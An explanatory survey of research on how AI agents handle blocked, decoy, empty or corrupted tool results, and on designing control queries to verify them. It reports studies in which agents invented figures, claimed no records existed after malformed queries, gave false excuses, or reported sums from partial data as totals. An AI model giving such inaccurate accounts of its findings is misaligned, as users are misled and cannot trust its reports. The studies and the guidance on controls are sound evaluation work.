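Zhang checked whether cited sources still supported their claims in 6,156 claim-source pairs from ExpertQA, to see how much an unusable page can distort a finding. A language model compared each claim with the passage recorded in 2023 and with the current page. Zhang counted a source as silently changed if the old passage supported the claim and the current page did not.

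When Zhang treated every HTTP 200 response as content, 274 of 1,254 sources (21.9%) appeared to have changed. After Zhang excluded the unusable responses, the figure was 57 of 981 (5.8%). The other 217 apparent changes were fetch failures. Of these, 73 were block pages or challenges and 48 were shells or partial pages, so a human visitor may still have been able to see the original text. The remaining 96 were errors, substitutes or parked domains. Many of those sources were probably gone, but dead links need a different repair from rewritten pages.

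The 5.8% is not exact either, because the same DeepSeek model labelled the pages and judged the claims. But the simple checks alone lowered the apparent rate to 10.2%, so the inflation is evident even without that model's labels.

The error can also reverse a comparison. Two of the systems behind the ExpertQA answers took their sources from Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. When every 200 counted as content, 33.3% of sources appeared to have changed for the system that searched before writing its answer, and 30.1% for the system that added sources afterwards. With the unusable pages removed, the rates were 6.2% and 10.3%, respectively. The corrected rates are based on only 6 to 26 cases per system, so the new order may be due to chance.

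Studies of link rot, the gradual disappearance of linked pages, can undercount dead links if they rely on status codes. In Zhang's sample, 11.8% of the cited addresses were dead by status code, but the share was 16.0% when error, substitute and parked pages that returned a 200 status code were included. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), a study of whether dead links survive in web archives, relied on status codes and acknowledges that it did not look for soft 404s.

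### Sites that refuse automated visitors

Many sites refuse a fetch with an explicit error code. In Zhang's measurement, the static fetch returned 403, 429 or 401 (login required) for 21.5% of pages.

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited the homepages of 10,000 popular sites from a data centre in Germany, using Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. They counted a response of 403, 429 or 503 ("service unavailable") as a block. Chromium without a window was blocked on 15.2% of the sites, and each of the other three set-ups on about 7%. More than 2,000 of the addresses had no working website, so about a fifth of the sites that answered blocked Chromium without a window.

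Such codes can also come from an overloaded server or a country restriction, so Gundelach and colleagues looked for signs of bot detection. Of the 1,554 sites that blocked at least one set-up, 59% sent a page that identified a known bot-detection product. Another 23% blocked some set-ups but not others, which suggests they were reacting to the browser. The remaining 18% blocked every set-up that got a response, and the cause is unclear.

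Blocking depended more on which company delivered a site's pages than on the site's popularity. Of the sites delivered by Cloudflare, 37% blocked at least one set-up, compared with 26% of those delivered by Akamai. Akamai's block pages are particularly easy to misread because they usually look like generic server errors, so an agent may report that a site is down when it is working for everyone else. Gundelach and colleagues could infer the cause by comparing browsers, and fetching the page from a second network location can also help, but an agent with only one response from one browser can't make either comparison.

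Gundelach and colleagues' figures exclude block pages that arrive with status 200, and they cover only homepages. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, crawled 2,000 popular sites and found that blocking increased on later pages. On sites where the crawler recorded at least six pages, an ordinary automated Chromium browser was refused on 0.2% of first pages but on 10.4% of the next five. The 0.2% is low partly because of how these sites were selected, since a crawler that cannot load the homepage rarely reaches a sixth page. The increase still matters for fact-checking because the evidence an agent needs is seldom on the homepage. A homepage that loads is therefore a poor positive control for an article on the same site.

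A page's text can reveal a refusal that its status code doesn't show. *Web Crawl Refusals* (Ansar, 2024) searched a snapshot from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for 147 text patterns typical of refusal pages and found an explicit refusal on about 1.68% of sites. That is far below the other rates, but the study used a different crawler and counted only refusals stated in words.

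### Decoy pages

Some sites serve decoy pages to suspected bots instead of blocking them. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced a feature that does this. When it detects unauthorised crawling, it places hidden links on a site's real pages that lead to a maze of AI-generated ones. Cloudflare reasons that blocking a bot alerts its operator, who then changes tactics, whereas a decoy wastes the bot's time and helps to identify it. Site owners have to switch the feature on, and it is available to all customers, including free ones. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *AI Labyrinth*, bots that obey a site's instructions not to crawl will ignore the links.

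Cloudflare bases the decoy text on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. But the text is unrelated to the site, so an agent that follows a hidden link could credit a newspaper or a company with statements it never published. An agent that opens only the address a user gave it should avoid the decoys, because they do not replace the requested page.

A site owner can also have a bot sent a different page from the one it requested. Akamai's technical documentation page *Security Failover Protection* describes a setting that sends requests from bots to an alternate page or site "to mislead and redirect bad bots". The companies' pages show that site owners have these options, but not how many use them.

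A decoy can pass all the simple checks, since it may be long, readable and free of redirects. If a server sends every suspected bot to the same alternate page, the agent can detect this by requesting a random address, which will return that page too. If the decoys vary, the agent needs a positive control, meaning another page in the same part of the site whose correct text it already has. Getting the wrong text for that page would show that the server is diverting the agent. The address being checked could still return a decoy even if the control's text is correct.

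## What do agents do with empty and broken results?

A misleading response does harm only if the agent accepts it. To find out how often that happens, Li and colleagues gave twelve language models a search tool connected to live commercial services. They asked questions in ordinary English, such as how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. Each model could read the service's response and query again, for up to four turns, before answering the user. Another model then sorted the answers.

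Many of the questions depended on the department filter, whose description gives "executive" as its only example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a department term that returned nothing. They failed in only 9 of 178 attempts with two filters whose descriptions listed all the accepted terms. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, for instance, they sent the vendor's word, "valid", all 23 times. When Li and colleagues put the department terms into a list of permitted values, the failures fell to 0 of 89.

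Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with zero rows. In 41% of those, the agent told the user that no such people existed, as in "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12%, the agent invented a figure, such as 120,000 people in human resources, when the true numbers are in the millions.

Most answers hedged, and only 28% said without qualification that there was nothing to find. One of Anthropic's models reported zero results and then listed possible reasons, including that the department filter might need a different value. The filter value was the actual fault, but the published list of retries suggests that the agent never tested this. Li and colleagues object that hedging passes the problem to a user who knows less than the agent. But a hedge at least warns the user not to rely on the zero.

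The averages obscure large differences between models. One model said in 9 of 10 runs that nothing existed and never hedged, and several of its answers were just "0". Another accounted for 8 of the roughly 11 invented figures, so the 12% is a poor guide to how a typical model behaves. When the vendor accepted the obvious search term and returned real rows, the models did not claim that nothing existed, so the false claims came from the empty results and not from a general habit of overclaiming.

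### Why trying other words did not help

Only 11 of the 94 runs included a retry, and none of those 11 recovered a result. Some agents sent the same word again. Agents looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", and got zero rows each time. The accepted term was "it". An agent can keep trying synonyms, but the vendor's list may not contain any of them. A near miss and a wild guess both returned zero rows, so agents could not tell whether they were getting closer.

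One agent set the department filter to "engineering" twice and got no results. It then removed the filter, received 42,619,384 rows, and tried "technology". The unfiltered query was a useful test because it showed that the service had plenty of records and that the filter had caused the empty results. But those 42.6 million people are spread across all departments. An agent that reported them as engineers would have replaced a false zero with an inflated count, without disclosing that it had removed the filter.

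Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep using a tool they have judged useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. When asked about individual results in a separate copy of the conversation, the agents called 97–100% of them useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. On most of the others, they kept searching until their eight actions ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 such questions unprompted, although it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

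The two experiments probably had different results because an agent can mistake a zero for an answer to "how many?", while an irrelevant paragraph leaves the question unanswered. Stopping also means something different in each. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for correct answers from memory, whereas an agent checking a source should stop and report that the search failed.

### How often agents notice a fault

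An early demonstration of this problem used a broken calculator. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models arithmetic problems together with a wrong result, made by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The models often copied the result and made up a justification for it. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 answered only 23% of the problems correctly. But when it only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it could recognise many errors that it otherwise passed on. Detection depended less on the size of the error than on how different the digits looked, so a large error could still go unnoticed.

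Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, studied agents that had to notice a fault in the middle of a longer task. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. The software injected at most one fault per trial. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter produced an error message, while silent corruption returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20–60% or a list with an item missing. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, excluding those in which the planned fault never occurred.

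Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Some of the 58.8% must therefore be false alarms that coincided with a fault. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate whether or not a value is corrupt, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values. The 58.8% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.7% to 71.2%, because the trials reuse the same 24 tasks.

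The detection rates for the three kinds of error message were within one percentage point of each other, even though a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. This suggests that agents were reacting to the message itself.

Corrupted values had little effect on the environment's final state. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and runs with a corrupted value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads changes its report but not the environment. A fact-checking agent's only output is its report, so a test that scores only the final state would miss its errors. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found a similar gap. Corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed the task's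 own check.

Three of Kraishan's six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. Compared with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek gap could easily be chance. Three pairs are too few to say much about reasoning models in general.

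Kraishan also prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning, to check briefly after each call whether the result was as expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning did help the models that were given the broken calculator. Kraishan suggests this may be because they had only one result to judge and no plan to carry out.

### Partial data and silent ingestion

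Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked agents' final answers instead of signs that the agents had noticed a problem. Their four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks with known answers. The researchers planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs and classed each outcome as correct, fabricated (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value) or an honest failure (the agent gave no result or said the data were unavailable). The table shows the outcomes for six of the nine kinds of fault.

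| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run with partial data, the agent received half of the rows in a file and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was 48,750. The agent added the rows correctly but wrongly assumed that it had all of them, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for this error.

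Kaynar and colleagues call it *silent ingestion* when an agent accepts faulty data at first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on them. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a fabricated answer. Too few agents repeated the call more than once to show whether that helps. It would probably have helped little here, because the software damaged the data again on every retry. Getting the same response twice is therefore poor evidence that the response is complete.

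The 38.3% for partial data is probably too low as an estimate of how agents treat damaged results. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault left the result unchanged, for instance because the result had only one row.

Different faults affected different tools and tasks, so the table cannot show that the content of the response caused the fabrication. To test whether it did, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned.

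| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A statement that the data were unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Agents fabricated about twice as many answers when they received partial data as when they received either an empty result or a denial. The counts for empty results and denials differed by only about a dozen runs out of 324 each, which may be chance.

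The rate of honest failure hardly changed. Agents that got nothing, or a denial, more often found the correct answer by another route, which the researchers had built into every task. The denial seems to have led them to look elsewhere without making them more likely to admit failure. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that denials drive honest failure. The 78.1% for "permission denied" may be due in large part to how few of those runs reached the right answer by any route. When the researchers let agents change the file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

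Fabrication rates also differed by model. Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. The kind of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication (6.1%) than the model did (3.8%), but most of the variation came from something else.

When Kaynar and colleagues ran the same models with and without written step-by-step reasoning, removing the reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% and left the share of correct answers unchanged. This seems to contradict Kraishan, whose reasoning models noticed fewer faults, but Kraishan compared separate versions of each model. Kraishan also counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so a model that spotted a bad value and worked around it without saying so would count as having missed it.

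### Values that no tool returned

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they have no data to work from. Its prompts asked for exact values from fictional company systems, such as the balance of a particular account, and every tool call returned something unusable. The model could not know the value from training or obtain it by retrying.

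On the main set of 688 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer 14.1% of the time. In nearly all of these answers, it gave a value that the response it received did not support. In the rest, it blamed a policy or limitation that did not exist. It gave no dishonest answers when the response had an error status. When the status was "ok", the rate depended on what the response contained in place of the value.

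| Response with status "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| The value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| The needed field missing | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

These figures include answers that repeat the faulty text as if it were the value, such as a balance of "[REDACTED]". A user would probably notice such an answer, which makes it less dangerous than an invented sum of money, so the 45.3% overstates the danger.

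Truncated responses caused the least trouble in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, while partial data caused the most in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. The results are compatible. Sethi and colleagues cut the text off before the value, so agents had nothing to report, but Kaynar and colleagues' shortened files still contained rows to add up. In both experiments, agents went wrong more often when the response contained something that looked like an answer.

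### Error signals and content

Agents tend to respond more to error signals than to the content of a response. An agent can understand "permission denied" without knowing anything about the data, but to notice missing rows it needs some idea of how many there should be. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested agents on tasks with serious consequences. Agents sometimes carried on when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence, and they reacted more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence alone.

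An agent that gets an empty result can see that it has no data but not why. An empty result may still be safer than irrelevant data. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions and removed the articles that answered them from a search index of Wikipedia. The normal search tool then returned five irrelevant passages. Qwen3-8B declined to answer 15.2% of the questions in one set and 12.3% in the other when given those passages, and 85.6% and 96.7% when given an empty list instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 also declined more often with the empty list, going from 15.6% to 25.3% in one set and from 40.7% to 71.7% in the other.

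The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 do not fit the pattern. They declined to answer 1.4% of the questions after irrelevant passages, and only 3.2% when the tool returned a message that no reliable results were found. Otherwise they mostly answered from memory. After that message, they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong or evasive on about 43%, although Chandradevan and colleagues note that their text-matching method counts some correct answers as wrong.

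These were general-knowledge questions, for which memory is a reasonable source, so the result does not show that the same models would guess the balance of a private account. But a user who asks an agent to look something up will probably assume the answer came from the search. A clear error signal therefore does not guarantee that an agent will say it found nothing.

### Why the rates differ so much

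Published fabrication rates vary too widely to support a single estimate. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, injected empty, null and malformed responses with success codes and found fabrication in 56.6% of 396 valid runs. Sethi and colleagues found a rate of 8.1% for empty results alone.

Some of the spread comes from the question asked. An agent can easily mistake an empty response for a count of zero when asked how many engineers there are, but zero doesn't answer "what is the latest test result?" The results also depend on how hedging is defined. Li and colleagues found hedging in most answers, while Sethi and colleagues found it in only one of 5,111. But Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as hedged only if it gave a value with a warning. If an answer withheld the value and blamed the failed lookup, they counted it as an honest report.

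Broader scores also count other kinds of mistakes. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tested 19 models, and the best used its tools without a mistake in 86.33% of cases. The mistakes in the remaining cases include skipping a necessary tool and calling an unnecessary one, as well as ignoring results and making them up.

The studies also used different models, many of them old by the standards of December 2026.

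| Study | Models tested | Released | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+, Gemini 1.5 | 2024 or earlier | Correct arithmetic despite a wrong tool result |
| Li and colleagues | Twelve, including Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and Nova Pro | 2024–2026 | What the agent told the user after zero rows |
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and V3, two versions of Qwen3 | 2024–2025 | Whether the agent mentioned a problem |
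| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (two sizes), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4 | 2024–2026 | Final answer against the known truth |
| Sethi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three others in fewer tests | 2025 | Unsupported value or false excuse |
| Chandradevan and colleagues | Qwen3 (two sizes), Search-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 2025–2026 | Whether the agent declined to answer |

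None of these experiments includes the strongest models now available, and the results for newer models are mixed. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated far less than the older models tested with it, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were much less likely than Haiku 4.5 to answer "I don't know".

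## How is a control query designed?

A control query should differ from the real query only in having a known answer. It has to go to the same endpoint with the same credentials and filters, and the same code has to read the response, because a control can reveal only faults in the steps it goes through. The control in the chat workspace left out the ID filter, so it could not reveal that the filter was malformed.

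Pant demonstrates a better control on an archive of four invented messages, small enough to check by eye.

| Message | Channel | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| M01 | CH01 | 2 January 2026 | alpha |
| M02 | CH02 | 2 January 2026 | alpha |
| M03 | CH01 | 3 January 2026 | beta |
| M04 | CH01 | 4 January 2026 | alpha |

A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January correctly returns nothing. To check this empty result without reading the whole archive, Pant searches for "beta" with the same channel and date filters. This search must return message M03. If it does, the filters let through a message that satisfies both, so they did not cause the empty result.

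A looser control would miss some faults. Suppose the agent writes 3 January as "2026-03-01", and the archive reads this as 1 March. A search for "alpha" with no filters still returns three messages, and a search for "alpha" in CH01 on 2 January, with the date written correctly, still returns M01. The search for "beta" fails if it repeats the mistaken date. An agent should therefore copy the filters from the real query character for character, because retyping them may correct the mistake that the control should detect.

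The "beta" control does not test the search term, so it would still pass if the agent had typed "alhpa" in the real query. A second control can keep the term and change the filters. A search for "alpha" in CH01 on 2 January must return M01. Together, the two controls use every part of the real query, but neither shows that a message about the same subject would contain the word "alpha".

The route also includes any changes made to the response before it reaches the agent. In one of Dip and colleagues' experiments, agents saw only the first 1,500 characters of each response. Zenodo, ChEMBL and DataCite put the total number of matches after the list of records, so the researchers had to move the total to the front. If a harness cuts responses like this, a control query that returns one short record would pass because its response arrives whole, even though the real response would lose its total.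 Pant's search program marks a shortened list as incomplete, and its checker then does not treat the list as evidence that anything is absent.

### Where the known answer comes from

The agent has to learn the control's answer without using the filter it is testing. Singh and colleagues looked up their test records on each resource's website before they judged what the API returned. An agent can similarly scroll through a channel, fetch a record by its ID or open a page in a browser. It can also find a record with a broad search and read its fields to confirm that it meets the filter's condition.

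It helps to write down the expected answer before running the control, because an agent that reads the response first can easily find reasons to accept it. Pant recorded the expected message IDs before writing the search program, along with a fingerprint of the archive that would reveal any change to the four messages.

The code that judges controls can also have faults. Pant put eight deliberate faults into copies of the programs, and the tests had to catch all of them. One was a checker that rejected a correct result of zero. This looks cautious, but it would make every real absence impossible to report.

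### The three-call comparison

Li and colleagues needed a test that software could run on hundreds of filters without anyone picking records by hand. Their method makes three calls that differ in one parameter. The base call leaves the parameter out, the valid call sets it to a value that should work, and the doubtful call sets it to the value being tested. The software compares the number of results from each call and the identities of the first five rows. Comparing the rows helps distinguish different sets of results that happen to be the same size.

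| Response to the doubtful call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| The same as the valid call | The server understood the variant |
| Nothing, although the valid call returned something | Silent empty |
| The same as the base call | Silent drop |
| Anything else | Silent coercion |

In the people-search example, the doubtful value "51-200" returned the same 160,884 results as the base call with no size filter, so the verdict is a silent drop. The doubtful value "vice_president" returned no results, although the valid "vp" returned 28,417, so the verdict is a silent empty.

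These verdicts can go wrong in several ways, and Li and colleagues added controls as the data exposed them.

- They sent every base call twice, because a live database can change between calls. The response was identical in 42 of 47 repeats.
- They required the base call to return something, since a filter has no visible effect on an empty list.
- They dropped a parameter if the server rejected the value that was supposed to be valid. This removed 22 of the 135 parameters they tried.
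- They excluded a parameter if even the valid call matched the base call, which removed another 42.
- They repeated every rejection, to separate real errors from throttling.

The base call also needs to return many results, because a working filter may well remove nothing from a short list. Li and colleagues tested 19 free-text parameters to see whether the server ignored every value, and nine appeared to have no effect. They considered only two of those cases conclusive, both with more than 246 million rows. The other seven searches returned between 2 and 50 rows.

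Designing a control query is harder for an agent than for the researchers, because the agent may not have a value known to be valid. Li and colleagues advise agent builders to repeat an empty search without the filter, and suggest that this is an easy way to tell a misunderstood query from a true zero. But finding records in the broader search shows only that there were records for the filter to remove. In Pant's archive, for example, a search for "alpha" in CH01 finds two messages without the date filter and none on 3 January, even though the filter is working correctly.

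When a search for people in the "engineering" department returns no one, a person the agent already knows to be an engineer is a better control than the example in the documentation. The department filter accepted that example, "executive", which shows that the filter works but not that "engineering" is one of its terms. If the service can search by name, the agent looks for the known engineer with the department set to "engineering", and then again without the department. If the person appears only in the second search, the vendor does not file that person under "engineering", and the zero for the whole department is unreliable. If the record includes a department field, the agent can also read the vendor's own term there, which it failed to find by guessing synonyms.

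### Relations between queries

When the agent has no record with a known answer, or the API returns only a count, it can use a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that links the outputs of two or more related queries. The agent can test this rule without knowing the right answer to any of the queries. For example, a program that finds the smaller of two numbers should give the same result whichever number comes first.

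For counts, Dip and colleagues use an identity. If N stands for the number of matching records, then

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or does not, so those two counts must add up to the total for A. Suppose a catalogue holds 400 samples, of which 120 are tumour samples (A), 250 passed a quality check (B), and 90 meet both conditions. The table shows what different servers would return.

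| What the server does | N(A and B) | N(A and not B) | Sum | N(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both conditions | 90 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Ignores the quality condition | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Joins the conditions with "or" | 280 | 240 | 520 | 120 |
| Reports at most 5 matches | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Ignores the tumour condition | 250 | 150 | 400 | 400 |
| Does not recognise the value "passed" | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

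The identity exposes the faults in the second, third and fourth rows, where the sum differs from N(A). In the last two rows, the identity holds even though the answer is wrong.

The agent can catch an ignored tumour condition by testing the identity again with the conditions in the other order. The server then returns 250 for passed samples that are tumours, 250 for passed samples that are not tumours, and 250 for all passed samples. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they add up to 500. Dip and colleagues therefore test every condition in a query. On simulated faults, this flagged 97.2% of the faulty results, compared with 88.0% when only the last condition was tested.

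Reordering does not help when the server does not recognise a value. The server finds no samples labelled with the unknown term and correctly finds that all 120 tumour samples lack the label, so the counts always add up. The count identity detects a filter that the server has ignored, but detecting this false zero, another silent empty, requires a positive control with a known record.

The identity can also fail when the count the agent asked for is right. If 10 of the 120 tumour samples have no recorded quality result, a database may leave them out of both "passed" and "not passed", and the two parts add up to only 110. Adding a third query for samples with the field missing fixes this. A server that cannot process "not" will also break the identity. Dip and colleagues found that the identity held for all 25 correct queries they tried on live services, which is encouraging, but the sample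 is small.

A simpler relation is the *value swap*. The agent repeats the query with a different value in the filter and checks that the count changes. Since the NCBI gene database ignores the parameter "organism=human", "organism=mouse" would return the same 37,885 genes. The value swap caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that real APIs ignored, missing one at Zenodo and one at DataCite. Two values can have the same count by chance, especially when the counts are small, so comparing the records as well is safer if the API returns them.

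The value swap needs only one extra query per filter, and it works on APIs that can't express "not". Dip and colleagues read the documentation of 13 public APIs and judged that 56 of 84 operations allow a value swap and 25 allow the count identity. Where an API publishes its list of parameters, an agent can catch a misnamed filter with even less work by comparing the name with the list, but this misses a badly formatted value in a correctly named filter. The count identity or the value swap flagged all 15 such values that live servers ignored, and neither flagged the correct spellings.

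These relations test whether the server applied the query it received, not whether the agent wrote the right query. Dip and colleagues examined 60 wrong answers that agents had given after querying real APIs and found that the count identity would have caught 8. In 14 cases, the agent had dropped one of the two conditions, so the identity couldn't be tested. In the other 38, the identity held because the agent had written a different but self-consistent query, such as one that used plain words instead of the database's named field.

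### Relations that real services broke

Software testers developed metamorphic relations because they often don't know what a program's correct output is. If a music service finds 21 albums for the word "redhouse", nobody can easily tell whether it should have found more. *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs* (Segura, Parejo and colleagues, 2018) describes six general patterns for such relations and tests them on Spotify and YouTube. Five of the patterns apply to searches, and the services broke each of these at least once. The sixth applies to creating and updating records.

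| Relation | Violation |
|---|---|
| Sorting should not change which items appear | YouTube found 46 videos for "mistrustfully", but 4 when sorted by date |
| Page size should not change the total | Spotify found 21 albums for "redhouse", but 27 with larger pages |
| Adding a filter should not add items | Spotify found 35 albums for "banana boat", but 45 when limited to those playable in Spain |
| Searches that exclude each other should not overlap | YouTube returned a video from 25 May 2015 in a search for videos published before 1 May |
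| The parts should add up to the whole | Spotify found 27 albums for "mended", but 1 that also matched "with" and 25 that did not |

In the last row, Spotify's search violates the count identity. The two partial searches returned 1 and 25 albums, but the full search returned 27, including one that appeared in neither part. Spotify's developers later changed the search, and the fault no longer occurred. Segura and colleagues wrote 60 relations and ran 4,720 tests across all the services. The services violated 21 of the relations, which led to 11 reported faults. The developers or other users confirmed 10 of them.

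Segura and colleagues also planted 317 faults in four APIs written by students, and their tests caught 302. Seven of the 15 they missed made the API return nothing or everything, whatever the query. An empty list is a subset of another empty list, and zero plus zero is zero, so most of the relations the tests check still hold. Segura and colleagues are not worried by these faults because any sensible manual test would find them. That is fair for developers who test their own software, but an agent still needs a positive control because it cannot assume that anyone has run such a test today with its credentials.

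Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, applied the same idea to database software. They split a query into parts and checked whether the combined results matched the original query's result. Using three parts avoids the false alarm described above, because a database condition can be true, false or unknown (when a value is missing). They found 175 bugs in systems such as MySQL and SQLite. Of these, 77 were logic bugs, in which the database returns a wrong result, for example by leaving out a row. Users are likely to miss such errors.

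Segura and colleagues wrote the relations by hand from the documentation. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) uses language-model agents to propose the relations and turn them into test code. The agents produced tests that ran on two real APIs, but many failed before they could check the relation because the server crashed or did not match its documentation.

### Random identifiers

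Most searches allow a value swap or a count identity, but a lookup of a single item usually does not. Of the 16 operations that fetch a record by its ID in Dip and colleagues' survey, only five allowed any such check. When an agent checks whether a username or domain name exists, its control can instead be a lookup of a random name that almost certainly does not exist, just as requesting a random web address can reveal soft 404s.

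Sherlock is an open-source program that checks whether a username has an account on hundreds of websites. Some sites return a normal-looking page for any username, so the program may report accounts that do not exist. Apify's *Sherlock Username Scraper* describes a tool that uses Sherlock's list of sites and adds a negative control. When one of its 481 sites appears to have the account, the tool checks a decoy username on the same site. If the decoy also appears to have an account, the tool drops that site from the results.

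Running the decoy only after a hit saves queries, but it can't detect false misses. If a site blocks the tool and the tool treats the refusal as "no such user", the username will look free even if it is taken. To detect this, the agent needs to query an account that it knows exists on that site.

Dropping unreliable sites also reduces coverage. According to the Sherlock Project's *False Positive Remediation* (2025), Sherlock now regularly tests sites prone to false positives and leaves out those that fail. This has made it more accurate on average, but it covers fewer sites as websites change. A report that a username appears nowhere should therefore list the sites the tool left out.

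A random decoy name must follow the site's rules for real names. If usernames can have at most 15 characters and the decoy has 25, the site may reject it for its length, and the control will pass without testing anything. Twelve random lowercase letters are enough for most purposes. There are 26¹² such names, about 95 million billion, so even on a site with three billion accounts the chance of hitting a real one is at most about one in 32 million. The agent should also generate a new name each time, since somebody could register an old decoy or a server could return a stored response.

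For domain names, the same control tests the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. DNS should return an NXDOMAIN response when a name does not exist. Some networks replace that response with the address of their own page, which makes every name seem to exist. Google's Chrome browser detects such networks by looking up three random names of 7 to 15 letters each, according to APNIC's *Measuring NXDOMAIN responses* (2023).

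An agent that checks a domain should give the random name it uses as a control the same ending as the real one, because different servers handle ".com" and ".de". Even when the lookup works, finding no address doesn't show that a domain is available to register, since a registered domain may have no address in the DNS.

### Expiry, live data and cost

A control works only as long as its known answer stays true. If someone deletes the message, account or page that the control looks for, the control fails even though the probe works. Old published papers and official accounts are safer choices than a colleague's chat message because they are less likely to disappear. Two unrelated controls also help, because their records are unlikely to disappear at the same time. If only one control fails, the agent can fetch its record directly to see whether it still exists.

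Search indexes can lag, so a question about recent events needs a recent control, even if an older one would stay usable for longer. With a filter such as "last seven days", the agent has to choose a new control each time. If the agent has write permission, it can create a record and then search for it, much as laboratories add a known template to a patient's sample. In a shared workspace, it should ask before creating the record and remove it afterwards.

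Controls should run close in time to the real query, because access can expire and servers can start to throttle. In their study of live APIs, Dip and colleagues measured the correct count immediately before and after each agent's run. An agent can similarly run a control just before and just after an important query.

The same query may return different results even when repeated in quick succession. In Li and colleagues' tests, one query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042. If they had required exact equality, a filter that the service ignored could have appeared to remove one record. They therefore set a tolerance for each endpoint, based on how much the results of the repeated base call had changed.

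If the total changes between queries, a control can miss a fault as well as raise a false alarm. In Dip and colleagues' test with badly formatted dates on iNaturalist, four wrong counts passed the value swap because the total had changed slightly between the two queries, so the ignored filter seemed to have an effect. A tolerance for small differences would have prevented this, but it also makes a filter that removes only a few records look ignored. To deal with changing data, Segura and colleagues repeated any test that failed and recorded only the failures that recurred.

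Some totals are not exact enough for any of these comparisons. YouTube's total was approximate, and it differed from the number of videos returned in 26.8% of Segura and colleagues' searches. For one search, YouTube reported 3,899 results and returned 16. The researchers counted the returned videos instead, which was slower.

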